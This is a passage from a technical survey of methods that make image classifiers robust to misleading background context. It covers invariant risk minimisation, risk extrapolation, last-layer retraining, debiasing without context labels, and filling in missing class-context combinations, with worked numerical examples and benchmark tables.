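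The method divides the network into a representation Φ, which turns an image into features, and a classifier w, which turns features into a prediction. With R_e as the average loss in environment e, the objective is

minimise Σ_e R_e(w ∘ Φ), where w must also be the best possible classifier on top of Φ in every environment.

Checking this condition exactly would require a separate optimisation for each environment at every step. Arjovsky and colleagues therefore propose an approximation called IRMv1:

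minimise Σ_e [ R_e(Φ) + λ × (dR_e(w · Φ)/dw at w = 1)² ].

In this version, Φ is the network's final score and w is a dummy number that multiplies it. If a slightly larger or smaller w would reduce the loss in some environment, the network's scores are underconfident or overconfident there, and the squared derivative of the loss with respect to w adds a penalty, scaled by the constant λ. At each training step, the program takes images from every environment, computes the loss and penalty for each, adds them up and updates the network.

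Suppose camels stand on sand as often as cows stand in pastures, so the background points to the right animal in 80% of images in the first environment and 90% in the second. A classifier that uses only the background gives every image a score of +s or −s, and the derivative is

s × (the probability that s corresponds to − the share of images where the background is right).

A score of 1.73 corresponds to a probability of 85%. The derivative is then 1.73 × (0.85 − 0.80) = 0.087 in the first environment and −0.087 in the second. With λ at 10,000, the two penalties add up to about 150, far more than the ordinary losses of about 0.5 and 0.3. If a shape feature were right in 85% of images in both environments, a classifier based on it would have the same scores and no penalty.

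If each context in the table of dogs and cats is an environment, the grass environment has only dogs. A network that gives every photograph on grass a confident score for "dog" has almost no loss and almost no penalty, whether it recognised the dog or the grass. At a score of 10, the penalty, which is a squared derivative, is about 0.0000002. The same holds for cats on snow. The classifier that uses the ground on grass and snow, and the animal in water, therefore also satisfies IRMv1.

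Filling the empty cells would not necessarily solve this. Suppose the snow environment has 5 dogs and 100 cats, and the grass environment has 100 dogs and 5 cats. The ground is visible in the photograph, so a network can apply odds of 20 to 1 for "cat" on snow and 20 to 1 for "dog" on grass. Its predictions would then be the best possible in both environments, as IRM requires, but would still rely on the ground. Arjovsky and colleagues' definition compares predictions only for feature values that the environments share, and "snow" occurs in just one of them. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* (2020) states more generally that IRM should not be expected to improve on ordinary training if the relation between image and label is the same in all environments.

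The cows and camels example avoids this problem because the odds that an animal in a pasture is a cow differ between the two countries, and the photograph does not reveal the country. IRM is therefore better suited to environments that contain the same contexts in different proportions, such as the 97% and 87% in the one-to-one splits of Spawrious, than to environments with one context each.

IRMv1 has other weaknesses. According to *Meta-Learned Invariant Risk Minimization* (2021), its theoretical guarantee requires more environments than misleading features, and it can fail badly with fewer. *The Missing Invariance Principle Found* (2022) cites evidence that IRMv1 behaves quite differently from IRM and fails even on simple problems. The penalty is still influential, and *Robust Invariant Representation Learning by Distribution Extrapolation* (2025) lists five later methods that build on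 it.

Risk extrapolation (REx) compares the losses themselves. Its simpler form, V-REx, adds a penalty on their variance across environments:

minimise Σ_e R_e + β × variance of the R_e.

A classifier that relies on pastures does better in an environment where 90% of cows stand in pastures than in one where 80% do, so its losses differ and the penalty is positive. The other form, MM-REx, extends group DRO by allowing negative weights. With losses of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.7 and a minimum weight of −1, the weights are −1, −1 and 3, and the objective is −0.2 − 0.3 + 2.1 = 1.6. The group DRO objective would be 0.7. With negative weights, training may increase the loss in the easiest environment to bring it closer to the others.

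This "extrapolation" is to more extreme proportions than any in training. In the main demonstration, a digit's colour predicts its label more reliably than its shape does in training, and the relation between colour and label is reversed in the test. But colour and label are never perfectly linked, so the training set already contains the combinations that are common in the test. For the dogs and cats, REx can only reweight the losses on existing images, whether the weights are positive or negative. A classifier with zero loss on grass, snow and water also has zero variance in loss across them. Mahajan and colleagues can estimate a missing cell from filled ones, but only by assuming that class and context contribute additively to the image.

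REx also has a drawback when some contexts are harder than others. If half-submerged dogs are difficult for any classifier, the only way to equalise the losses may be to do worse on dogs on grass. IRM has the advantage in that case because it does not require equal losses.

### Retraining the last layer

The methods so far change how the whole network learns. Last-layer retraining leaves most of it alone. *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* introduced the method as deep feature reweighting, and *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* (2023) sets out the steps:

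1. Train a network in the ordinary way.
2. Freeze everything except the last layer, which turns features into class scores.
3. Compute the features of a small set of images with equal numbers from every group.
4. Fit a new last layer to them by logistic regression, which finds the weights that best predict the class.

The idea is that ordinary training already produces usable object features but gives too much weight to background features. The earlier result on birds supports this, since the network recognised them once the researchers removed the backgrounds. The method takes minutes on a single graphics processor, even for a large network trained on ImageNet. It needs context labels only for the retraining set, whereas group DRO needs them for the training images (Ye, Zheng and Zhang, 2025, *Improving Group Robustness on Spurious Correlation via Evidential Alignment*).

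A balanced set of ten images from each of the four filled cells would do little to help a classifier recognise a dog on snow, because the ground identifies the animal in all 20 images on land. If ten dogs on snow and ten cats on grass are added, the ground predicts the animal correctly in only 20 of the 40 images on land, which is no better than chance. Giving it weight would then not improve logistic regression's predictions. A real network has hundreds or thousands of features and would need more than these 60 images, but its balanced set must also include the missing combinations. Once it does, dogs on snow are no longer unseen, and a good score on them should be reported as a result for a rare combination.

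In *Birds of a Feather Flock Together*, Zaazou and Thomas (2026) compare methods on Waterbirds with both the standard 95% correlation and a perfect one. They leave last-layer retraining out of the second comparison because earlier work had shown that it fails without images from the minority groups. Their own method exceeds 90% worst-group accuracy with the perfect correlation, but it first trains the network on cut-out birds pasted onto random backgrounds, which supply the missing combinations of bird and background.

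Using only last-layer features may also be a limitation. Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky (2024) note that a network can discard important information about the object before the last layer. In *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations*, they fit the new classifier to features selected from all layers and report significantly better worst-group accuracy on several standard benchmarks.

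### The positivity requirement

Causal inference has a name for the condition that the empty cells violate. Context influences both what appears in a photograph and which label is likely, so it is a *confounder*, a common cause that creates a misleading link. The standard correction is the *backdoor adjustment*, which Wang and colleagues write as

P(Y | do(X)) = Σ_t P(Y | X, t) × P(t).

Here X is the image, Y the label and t a context or group of contexts. The "do" marks the prediction that would hold if context had no influence on what appears in the image. One computes it by estimating the label separately within each context, then averaging the estimates with weights P(t) that do not depend on the image. Wang and colleagues give every context the same weight.

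The estimates within a context are meaningful only if every class occurs there, a condition called *positivity*. If we train a separate classifier for each context in the table, the one for grass is trained only on dogs and always predicts "dog", while the one for snow always predicts "cat". The one for water is trained on both, and we can assume it is always right. Averaging the three gives a 2/3 probability of "dog" for any photograph of a dog and 1/3 for any photograph of a cat. The grass and snow classifiers give the same output for every photograph, so the difference between these probabilities comes entirely from the 20 images in water. If there were more classes and no context contained them all, no classifier would be trained to tell all of them apart.

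### Results on NICO with context labels

Wang and colleagues tested methods of this kind in 2021 on the NICO split described earlier. Besides IRM and REx, they included Unshuffle, which trains a separate classifier for each environment and penalises differences between the classifiers' weights. All three used the human context labels to form environments. The baseline was ResNet-18, a small network, trained in the ordinary way.

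| Method | Test accuracy with context labels | Test accuracy without them |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, ordinary training | Not used | 42.61% |
| IRM | 41.46% | 41.23% |
| REx | 41.15% | 41.52% |
| Unshuffle | 43.00% | 41.61% |

The context labels gave no clear benefit. IRM and REx scored below ordinary training, and Unshuffle scored 0.39 points above it, but these differences are too small to rank the methods. Wang and colleagues' description implies 6,500 test images, which would give a sampling error of about 1.2 points either way. However, nearly all their published NICO scores match a whole number of correct images out of 1,300. If the test set had only 1,300 images, the error is about 2.7 points. The scores also combine results on familiar object-context combinations, unseen combinations and new contexts, so a method could have gained on one and lost on another.

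Results were more varied on the many-to-many splits of Spawrious, which test only unseen combinations. In Lynch and colleagues' tests, IRM did much better than ordinary training on the medium split, slightly better on the hard one and worse on the easy one. So dividing the data into environments can help with unseen combinations, but not reliably.

Wang and colleagues also varied the number of environments on NICO. Accuracy was fairly stable with two to four environments but dropped sharply when each context was its own environment. They attribute the drop to a violation of positivity, which is consistent with their split, since cats are the only animals labelled "in street" in training. Very small environments may also have contributed, because some combinations in the tail of the distribution have only a few images.

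They remedy this by merging contexts into larger environments until each contains every class. In the experiments, they sorted the images by context and cut the list into equal parts, usually four. But a merged environment can satisfy positivity without adding any of the missing evidence. If grass and snow in the table are merged, that environment has 100 dogs and 100 cats, and water forms another with ten of each. Both animals now occur in both environments, but in the larger one a classifier can still identify every animal from the ground alone. Wang and colleagues do not explain how they ordered the contexts, so it is unclear how often this happened in their environments.

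Merging also makes it harder to separate the context from the object, which can lead to *over-adjustment*, removing useful evidence along with misleading evidence. In Wang and colleagues' example of birds with spread wings, one environment merges sky and grass, so it differs from the others in the birds' visible shape as well as in the background. Suppose wings are spread in 90% of its birds and 20% of the birds elsewhere. Spread wings then predict "bird" more strongly in one environment than in the other, just as pastures predicted "cow" more strongly in one country. A penalty on links that vary between environments applies to both. Wang and colleagues support this with attention maps in which the method with labelled environments misses the wings, though the maps don't measure how much accuracy is lost. Their own causal attention module forms its environments without context labels, partly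 to avoid this problem.

More detailed labels are another possible remedy. In *Class Is Invariant to Context and Vice Versa*, Qi, Tang and colleagues (2022) observe that context labels are usually incomplete, because people can easily label a scene "water" or "grass" but have trouble describing finer differences. As a result, they note, methods that use these labels may do worse than ordinary training. Labelling wing position separately from place would at least let a trainer balance wing position across environments. But ten places and two wing positions make 20 cells for birds instead of ten, and more of them will be empty.

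## Debiasing without context labels

Most training photographs have a class label but no context label. Several debiasing methods try to infer which photographs show an object outside its usual context and make the classifier learn more from them. If a training set has 100 photographs of cats on snow and 5 of dogs on snow, such a method should find the 5 dogs. This saves the cost of labelling contexts and may also catch contexts that nobody thought to label, but it assumes that the training set contains some of these unusual photographs.

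### Learning from Failure

Learning from Failure (Nam, Cha and colleagues, 2020) trains two networks side by side. The *biased network* is meant to rely on context as heavily as possible, so that its mistakes identify the images where context is misleading. The *debiased network*, which becomes the finished classifier, gives those images more weight in training.

Qi and colleagues describe how the method exaggerates the bias. If p is the probability that the network gives to the correct class, the usual loss, cross-entropy, is −ln p. The biased network instead uses *generalised cross-entropy*,

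GCE = (1 − p^q) ÷ q,

where q is a constant between 0 and 1. As q approaches 0, this becomes the usual loss. For larger q, its gradient is the usual gradient multiplied by p^q, so images that the network already gets right count for more, relative to those it gets wrong.

Suppose the biased network can detect only that the ground is snow. With the usual loss, it would learn odds of 20 to 1 for "cat", the ratio of the 100 cats to the 5 dogs. With generalised cross-entropy, it would learn odds of 20^(1/(1−q)) to 1, or about 21,700 to 1 if q is 0.7. The five dogs barely affect its prediction, and it misclassifies all of them.

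The debiased network multiplies its loss on each image by the weight

W = CE_biased ÷ (CE_biased + CE_debiased),

where each CE is one network's current cross-entropy on that image. Suppose that, early in training, the biased network gives a dog on snow a 5% probability of being a dog and the debiased network gives it 50%. The losses are 3.00 and 0.69, so the weight is 0.81. If the two networks give a cat on snow 95% and 80% for "cat", its weight is 0.19. The 100 cats then outweigh the 5 dogs by less than 5 to 1 instead of 20 to 1, and the ratio falls further as the biased network becomes more extreme.

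The weight depends on relative difficulty because some images are hard for reasons unrelated to context. If both networks have the same loss on a blurred image of a dog on grass, the image gets a weight of 0.5, however large that loss is. But the method assumes that context is easier to learn than the object. If the biased network also learns what dogs look like, its mistakes will include dogs of unusual breeds as well as dogs in unusual places. Qi and colleagues object that you cannot tell from a wrong prediction whether the object or the context caused it.

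### The causal attention module

The causal attention module (CaaM) of Wang and colleagues separates object from context inside the network. An ordinary attention module gives each feature a score z and multiplies the feature by a number between 0 and 1 that grows with z, which emphasises some parts of the image over others. CaaM makes two complementary versions of the features:

object features = σ(z) × features, context features = σ(−z) × features, with σ(z) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−z)).

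The two multipliers always add up to 1. A feature with a score of 2, for example, goes 88% to the object and 12% to the context. Nothing in this formula ensures that the "object features" describe the object, so the training has to bring that about:

1. Train an ordinary network and use its predictions to make a first division of the training images into subsets, usually four, by the rule in step 3.
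2. Keep the subsets fixed and minimise three losses. One makes the two sets of features together predict the class. Another makes the object features predict the class in the same way in every subset, with a penalty similar to that of invariant risk minimisation. The last trains a separate classifier to predict the class from the context features alone.
3. Keep the network fixed and move images between subsets to maximise the invariance penalty of that context classifier.
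4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 between 5 and 20 times, then keep only the object features and their classifier.

Suppose the context classifier treats snow as evidence for "cat". Step 3 can raise the penalty by putting the five dogs on snow into one subset with only a few of the cats and leaving the other cats elsewhere. Snow then predicts "dog" in that subset and "cat" in the rest. When step 2 runs again, any trace of snow in the object features is penalised, so training pushes the network to remove it.

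Wang and colleagues tested CaaM on their split of NICO. Each animal appears in seven contexts in training, with a long-tailed distribution of images across them, and three other contexts are held out. The table gives test accuracies for versions of ResNet-18.

| Method | Test accuracy |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training, no attention | 42.61% |
| Ordinary attention | 42.46% |
| ReBias, which discourages features that small patches of the image can reproduce | 45.23% |
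| CaaM, subsets from context labels | 45.77% |
| CaaM, learned subsets | 46.62% |
| CaaM, random subsets in place of step 3 | 43.38% |

CaaM's gain of 4.16 points over ordinary attention is larger than the likely sampling error, but its lead of 1.39 points over ReBias is not. The low score with random subsets suggests that step 3 accounts for much of the gain. With a small transformer, a different type of network, CaaM raised accuracy by only about 2 points, from 35.62% to 37.61%.

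Some evidence also suggests that CaaM changes which parts of an image the network uses. On ImageNet-9, 78.37% of the area with the strongest attention lay inside a box around the object with CaaM, compared with 69.73% with ordinary attention. However, a box includes some background, and Wang and colleagues show CaaM failing on images with several objects, such as horses beside people.

The overall score is a weak measure of accuracy on unseen combinations, because more than half of the test images show combinations from the training set. Wang and colleagues also report gains of 9.64% on frequent contexts and 13.37% on rare ones. But going by the stated test counts and context labels, the rare group contains 2,000 images of combinations that are rare in training, 2,300 of unseen combinations and 700 of new contexts. The larger gain could come from any of these. The appendix lists the held-out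 contexts but gives no separate accuracy for them.

The unit of these gains is also unclear. If both groups had gained at least 9.64 percentage points, the whole test set would have too, but it gained only 4.16. The figures may be relative gains averaged over the ten animals. To find out whether CaaM helps with dogs on snow, a reader would have to run the published code and score the 23 unseen combinations separately.

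### IRMCon

Qi and colleagues' own method, IRMCon, identifies context before using any classifier's mistakes. It is based on the idea that context stays the same across classes. Snow, for example, looks the same under a dog as under a cat. The method therefore treats each class as an environment and learns features in two ways at once.

First, it compares images within a class. A network learns to give a photograph and a slightly altered copy similar features, and to give other photographs of the same class different ones. If the photographs all show dogs, the network has to tell them apart by what varies between them, such as breed, pose or whether the dog is standing on snow. Qi and colleagues count everything that does not define the class as context, including breed and pose.

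Second, a penalty adapted from invariant risk minimisation favours features that work equally well in every class. Snow is one such feature, because it is useful for both dogs and cats. Floppy ears may distinguish one dog from another but are little use for distinguishing cats, so the penalty discourages them. The method then trains a biased classifier on these context features alone, using generalised cross-entropy, and calculates weights with the same formula as Learning from Failure. Because the biased classifier has little information about the animal, it should misclassify a dog because of the snow rather than the breed.

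Qi and colleagues compared the methods on Colored MNIST, a set of handwritten digits in which each digit has a usual colour. In the test, all ten colours are equally common for every digit, so a classifier that uses only colour scores 10%.

| Training images in the usual colour | ERM | Learning from Failure | IRMCon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 20.4% | 56.8% | 66.7% |
| 99.5% | 42.9% | 77.0% | 81.0% |
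| 99% | 59.2% | 82.5% | 85.3% |
| 95% | 85.7% | 86.8% | 92.2% |

Both methods help most when the correlation is strongest, but even at 99.9%, one image in a thousand does not follow it. MNIST has 60,000 training images, so if Qi and colleagues used them all, about 60 had an unusual colour. At 95%, about 3,000 would.

Sixty images can cover at most 60 of the 90 unusual pairs of digit and colour, so at least 30 pairs would be unseen. If colours are assigned at random, about 46 would be unseen on average. Each pair makes up about 1% of the test, so a classifier that got every seen pair right and every unseen pair wrong would score about 54%. Under these assumptions, IRMCon's 66.7% must include many correct answers on unseen pairs. Training on a green 7 can apparently help a classifier recognise a green 3 it has never seen, because it weakens the link between green and its usual digit. Learning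 from Failure's 56.8% is too close to 54% to support the same conclusion.

The gains were smaller on BAR, a set of photographs of six human actions, each with a typical setting, where backgrounds are much more complex than colour on a plain digit. With 99% of training images in the usual setting, ERM scored 52.9%, IRMCon 55.3% and Learning from Failure only 48.1%. At 95%, they scored 65.2%, 67.9% and 60.6% respectively. On PACS, where the new context is a picture style absent from training, IRMCon averaged 55.7%, ERM 54.3% and Learning from Failure 51.8%.

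In all these experiments, Qi and colleagues used a fifth of the original test images to choose the best model. For Colored MNIST, those images have evenly mixed colours, so they include combinations of digit and colour that were rare or missing in training. Someone with only the biased training set would have to choose a model without such images.

### NSF and CHORD

Two newer methods look for unusual images in the features of a network that has already been trained in the ordinary way. Both leave those features fixed and train a new last layer, so they take seconds. *Let Samples Speak* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) introduced Neutralizing Spurious Features (NSF), which starts by averaging the features of each class. NSF treats an image as bias-conflicting if it is closer to another class's average than to its own.

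A model with two features shows when this works. Let the animal feature be +1 for dogs and −1 for cats, and let the ground feature be +B for grass and −B for snow. If a share ρ of each class stands on its usual ground, the average dog has an animal feature of 1 and a ground feature of (2ρ − 1)B. A dog on snow is closer to the average cat only if

(2ρ − 1) × B² > 1.

When ρ is 95%, B has to exceed about 1.05, so the ground needs to be only slightly more prominent than the animal. If ρ falls to 75%, B has to exceed 1.41. NSF therefore depends on a strong context feature and may miss weaker biases, as Li and colleagues acknowledge.

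After splitting each class into two groups, NSF averages the group means with equal weight. In the model, averaging dogs on grass and dogs on snow this way gives a ground feature of zero. NSF then learns to shrink or shift each feature so that all images of a class move towards this neutral point, which mainly suppresses the ground feature. Finally, it trains the new last layer on equal numbers of usual images and unusual images that moved back to their own class. When Li and colleagues used random groups instead of NSF's on Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy dropped from 91.12% to 73.99%.

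*Let Samples Sing in Chorus* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) extends this approach with a method called CHORD. A bias that is hard to see in one network's features may be clearer in another's, so CHORD makes the same kind of split with several pretrained networks (six for most image tasks). It then tests each split in the features of the network it is correcting. An image counts as bias-conflicting only if it starts closer to the wrong class in those features and returns to its own class after the adjustment. Images confirmed by more splits generally appear more often when CHORD trains the last layer.

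The table gives the published worst-group accuracies on all seven benchmarks, including the text and speech ones. For the two speech datasets, each accuracy is an average over several ways of grouping the recordings.

| Benchmark | Class (context) | ERM | NSF | CHORD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Bird type | 72.60% | 91.12% | 93.11% |
| CelebA | Hair colour (gender) | 47.20% | 84.27% | 89.06% |
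| CheXpert | Illness in chest X-rays (groups from an earlier benchmark) | 31.21% | 70.21% | 71.43% |
| MultiNLI | How two sentences relate (negation words) | 68.12% | 73.12% | 75.25% |
| CivilComments | Toxicity of a comment (identities mentioned) | 57.06% | 79.51% | 80.52% |
| CREMA-D | Emotion in speech (speaker's sex, race and age) | 59.63% | 60.63% | 67.02% |
| MEAD | Emotion in speech (speaker's sex and intensity) | 48.35% | 50.77% | 52.84% |

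On Waterbirds, CHORD matches last-layer retraining with group labels, for which Li and colleagues quote 92.90%. On CelebA, its gains came with a drop in average accuracy from 95.60% to 90.78%. CHORD also depends on useful splits. When random splits replaced those from all six pretrained networks, its worst-group accuracy on CelebA was 75.28%, below the 84.27% it reached with no extra networks. Its test therefore does not reliably filter out bad splits.

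None of these results shows how well the methods handle unseen combinations. The standard Waterbirds training set contains all four pairs of bird and background, and neither paper describes removing a combination from any of the other benchmarks. The MEAD evaluation uses new speakers, but its groups are still pairs of emotion with sex or intensity.

NSF also uses the validation images to learn its adjustment, and CHORD uses them for every step after ordinary training. Because the Waterbirds validation set is balanced, ρ in the two-feature model is 50% and no image would be closer to the wrong class, so the theory behind NSF does not explain its success on Waterbirds. The methods need no context labels for these images, but they benefit from a set in which unusual combinations are common. For someone without such a set, a fairer test would use part of the biased training data instead.

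### When every training image follows the pattern

The methods have much less information to use when context and class correlate perfectly, as in Waterbirds-100%, because the training set doesn't show whether the label refers to the object or the context. For example, CHORD improved worst-group accuracy on CelebA both when it predicted hair colour with gender as the context and when it predicted gender with hair colour as the context. If every woman in the training photographs were blond and no man were, those two tasks would have identical labels.

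The table shows what each method could infer in that situation. Its entries are based on the methods' designs rather than on test results, since Qi and colleagues tested correlations only up to 99.9% and the NICO split has no perfect correlation across all its classes.

| Method | Evidence it uses | At a correlation of 100% |
|---|---|---|
| Learning from Failure | Images that a biased network gets wrong | Context fits every label, so differences in loss reflect blur, odd breeds or noise |
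| CaaM | Subsets in which context predicts class differently | No such subsets exist, because context predicts class perfectly in all of them |
| IRMCon | Features that vary within every class | The misleading context never varies within a class |
| NSF | Images closer to another class's average | Context moves no image towards the wrong class, and NSF leaves out any class with no such images |
| CHORD | The same, from several networks | Context moves no image towards the wrong class, so the splits offer no evidence about it |

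IRMCon already has trouble at 99.9%, where all the images of a class in one training batch may share the same colour. Qi and colleagues therefore use the biased network from Learning from Failure to pick more varied batches, but at 100% there would be no unusual images to pick. They also found that some of IRMCon's failures on BAR involve settings that occur almost only with one action, such as a pool with diving, and they suspect that only outside knowledge can help in such cases.

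Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Dual-Branch Cross-Projection Debiasing through Diffusion-based Disentanglement*, infer the context without searching for mistakes. They train an image generator that breaks each photograph into separate concepts, then train a simple classifier on those concepts. They presume that the concepts that most strongly drive this classifier's confident predictions are the context. The final network has one branch that learns to predict the class and another that learns to predict the presumed context. Each branch removes from its features the directions that the other uses.

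This procedure could still identify a concept when the correlation is 100%, because it does not need images that break the correlation. But it assumes that the concept with the most influence on the classifier is the context. If the animal had more influence than the snow, the method might suppress the animal. Its training also includes group DRO, which cannot learn from an empty group.

Many real gaps are less extreme. The NICO split, for example, has no dogs on snow in training, but it does have cats, sheep, monkeys and other animals there. Upweighting the sheep on snow, or placing them in a separate subset from the cats, weakens the link between snow and "cat", which may also help with dogs. In the street, only cats occur in training. If these methods work as intended, they should therefore help more with dogs on snow than with dogs in the street. A tester could check this by scoring the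 two combinations separately.

### Weaker and less common biases

Too little bias can also cause trouble. Kuang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Debiasing*, argue that benchmarks exaggerate how strong and widespread biases are, and that methods tuned on them can do harm elsewhere. They measure the *magnitude* of the bias from a context a by how far it changes the mix of classes:

magnitude(a) = Σ_y p(y) × ln[p(y) ÷ p(y | a)],

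where the sum runs over the classes y. The *prevalence* of bias is the share of images whose context has a magnitude above some threshold.

Suppose a training set has 1,000 images of dogs and 1,000 of cats, and 95 of the cats and 5 of the dogs are on snow. The magnitude for snow is 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.95) + 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.05) = 0.83. If dogs and cats are about equally common on each of the other backgrounds, only the 100 images on snow have a magnitude above a threshold of 0.1, so the prevalence is 100/2,000 = 5%. In a benchmark such as Waterbirds, where both backgrounds are strongly correlated with a class, the prevalence is 100%.

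Kuang and colleagues found a prevalence of 8% for gender and skateboards in COCO and 15% for race and predicted risk in COMPAS, a dataset about reoffending. They also proved that, with two classes and two contexts, both contexts can be strong clues to the class only if the classes and contexts occur in matching proportions. This is unusual. For example, most people with skateboards in a collection may be men, but most photographs of men contain no skateboard, so knowing that a photograph shows a man is little help in predicting whether it contains one.

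Low prevalence is a problem for Learning from Failure because most images are then *bias-neutral*, with a context that favours no class. The biased network can classify these only by learning the object. Once it does, its loss on them is low, so the weight formula gives them little weight in the debiased network's training, although they are the best examples of what the object looks like. Kuang and colleagues measured the effect on Colored MNIST, using a test set with balanced colours.

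| Bias in the training data | ERM | Learning from Failure | Learning from Failure, biased network trained on shuffled patches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong and widespread | 53.4% | 64.6% | 68.0% |
| Strong but uncommon | 89.8% | 63.3% | 89.1% |
| Weak and uncommon | 91.7% | 69.7% | 91.1% |
| None | 94.1% | 70.2% | 93.2% |

The last column shows results for a remedy called Debias in Destruction. It cuts each image into patches and shuffles them before passing them to the biased network, which destroys the object's shape but leaves its colour. The biased network can no longer learn the digit, so the neutral images keep their weight. This removes most of the damage. Where bias was strong but uncommon, it also raised accuracy on bias-conflicting images to 90.6%, compared with 85.2% for ERM. Shuffling is less suitable if the context also depends on shape, as an animal's pose does, or if a small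 patch is enough to recognise the object.

Learning from Failure has mixed results on photographs. In Kuang and colleagues' tests, it scored 51.69% on NICO against ERM's 42.61%, but 50.02% on Waterbirds against ERM's 56.53%. The NICO figures are comparable with CaaM's 46.62% only if the images and scoring match. Someone who does not know how biased a training set is can at least run the method on a similar set with balanced contexts, if one exists, to see how much it lowers accuracy.

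The evidence that real biases are mild comes from a few datasets, usually with one context attribute considered in each. A photograph has many attributes, and several uncommon biases may together affect a large share of the images. Prevalence can also be low when a combination of class and context is missing entirely. If all 100 animals on snow in the example were cats, the magnitude for snow would be infinite, because p(dog | snow) would be zero, but the prevalence would still be 5%. A classifier could learn what a dog looks like from the 1,000 dogs elsewhere, but it would have no example of a dog on snow.

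## Adding missing combinations to the training data

The direct way to teach a classifier to recognise dogs on snow is to add photographs of dogs on snow to its training data. But a dataset with 80 classes and 20 contexts has 1,600 combinations, and few projects can afford to photograph them all. Collectors therefore need to know which combinations to include so that a classifier can generalise to the rest, and whether composite or generated images can replace photographs.

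### Inferring one combination from three others

Suppose a network turns each photograph into a list of features, and the average features of every combination are the sum of an object part and a context part. The average for dogs on snow is then dog + snow. The earlier table has no such images, but it does have dogs in water, cats in water and cats on snow, which give

dog in water + cat on snow − cat in water
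= (dog + water) + (cat + snow) − (cat + water)
= dog + snow.

Subtracting the average features of cats in water from those of cats on snow gives the effect of replacing water with snow. Adding this difference to the average for dogs in water should give the average for dogs on snow. For example, if two features average (4, 1) for dogs in water, (1, 1) for cats in water and (1, 6) for cats on snow, the difference is (0, 5), so they should average (4, 6) for dogs on snow. The same method gives the average for cats on grass from the averages for cats in water, dogs on grass and dogs in water.

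Without the water images, the only remaining sums are dog + grass and cat + snow. If dogs on grass average (4, 3), the dog part could be (4, 0) and the grass part (0, 3), or the dog part could be (0, 3) and the grass part (4, 0). Both splits fit the training images equally well, but they give different averages for dogs on snow. If the snow part is (0, 6), the first split gives (4, 6) and the second gives (0, 9).

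For a larger table, draw a line between each class and every context in which it has training images. Under additivity, the filled cells determine a missing combination only if a path of lines connects its class to its context, as dog–water–cat–snow does. Connecting everything takes at least

number of classes + number of contexts − 1

filled cells. That is four for two animals and three backgrounds, exactly the number in the table, and only 99 of the 1,600 cells for 80 classes and 20 contexts.

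All of this depends on additivity, the assumption that a context shifts the features of every class by the same amount. Real images may violate it. Snow may cling to a dog's long coat but not to a cat's short one, and water may hide more of a small animal than of a large one. The calculation then gives the wrong answer, however many images the other three cells contain. If two classes both have images in the same two contexts, a tester can check the assumption by predicting one of the four averages from the other three.

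Small cells also make the inferred average noisy. If single photographs scatter around their cell's average with variance σ², the estimate for dogs on snow has variance (1/10 + 1/100 + 1/10)σ² = 0.21σ², which makes it about as precise as the average of five real photographs of dogs on snow. Adding ten photographs of each animal in water would raise that equivalent to about nine, for both dogs on snow and cats on grass. Collecting 20 photographs of the two missing combinations instead would give each cell ten real images, so direct collection is slightly better here even if additivity holds, and much safer if it does not. A shared context like water is more valuable in a table with hundreds of empty cells.

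Ordinary training may also fail to use the information. If the features are additive, a last layer that computes a weighted sum of them produces additive scores, so changing a cat to a dog shifts the average score by the same amount on any background. Suppose positive scores mean "dog", and the averages are +2 for dogs in water, −2 for cats in water and −10 for cats on snow. The shift is 4, so dogs on snow average −10 + 4 = −6 and are classified as cats. One remedy is to take the features of every cat on snow, add the average feature difference between dogs and cats in water, label the results "dog" and include them when training a new last layer.

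### More images or more combinations

Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025), in *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?*, measured how many combinations networks need. Their grid has two attributes with n values each, and every value appears in training with k values of the other attribute. For example, with ten digits, ten colours and k = 4, each digit appears in four colours and each colour on four digits. Training covers 40 of the 100 combinations, and the other 60 are used for testing.

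They trained a ResNet-50 from scratch to predict both attributes. The datasets included coloured digits, simple shapes and PUG, a set of computer-rendered animals against different backgrounds. With n = 3 and k = 2, the networks were almost perfect on the training combinations but much worse on the unseen ones. In each dataset, accuracy fell relatively little (3 to 17 points) for at least one attribute and far more for others. Accuracy on coloured digits fell by about 78 points to roughly 22%, below the 33% expected from guessing, which suggests that the network used the colour as evidence against the correct digit.

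More images of the same combinations did not solve the problem. Quadrupling the training set, to as many as 120,000 images in some datasets, still left gaps of 60 to 80 points. But this experiment used k = 1, so each colour appeared with only one digit. This creates the same ambiguity as in Waterbirds-100%, which no number of such images could resolve. The appendix reports a better test with n = 3 and k = 2, using photographs from MPI3D, a collection of objects in controlled scenes. More images did not help there either.

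Training on more combinations improved accuracy on unseen ones. With 60,000 images of coloured digits in both cases, accuracy on unseen combinations was 66.0% when each digit appeared in four of the ten colours and 95.1% when it appeared in eight. A transformer improved similarly, from 71.0% to 94.5%. Accuracy also rose when n increased and k stayed the same, even though this lowers the share of filled cells. A new context may therefore be worth adding even if the budget covers only a few classes in it.

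Uselis and colleagues chose the best training epoch by accuracy on the unseen combinations, to measure what the networks could do under favourable conditions. This makes the failures more convincing, but a practitioner, who would not have those test images, could probably not match the successes.

### Three phases of feature learning

To explain the improvement, Uselis and colleagues examined the networks' features in two ways. They trained new linear classifiers on images of all the combinations, to see whether the features still contained both attributes. They also computed

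R² = 1 − (squared error when a sum of parts predicts the features) ÷ (total squared variation in the features),

which is 1 if the features are perfectly additive. Three phases emerged as coverage grew.

| Combinations in training | New classifier trained on all combinations | Additivity | Original classifier on unseen combinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under about 10% | Below 80% | Little | About as good as guessing |
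| About 25–75% | Near 100% | Emerging | 60–80% |
| Over about 75% | Near 100% | R² above 0.8 | Above 90% on most datasets |

In the middle phase, the features encode the object, but the last layer misclassifies them when the context is unfamiliar. Retraining the last layer on data that includes the missing combinations can correct this. Below 10%, retraining helps less because the features are poor.

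The percentages come from simple images and may not apply to photographs of animals. The experiments also do not prove that additivity causes the higher accuracy, since both rise with coverage. But they show a problem with the inference from water to snow, because additive features would be most useful when few cells are filled, which is when a network trained from scratch is least likely to have them.

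### When two combinations per value are enough

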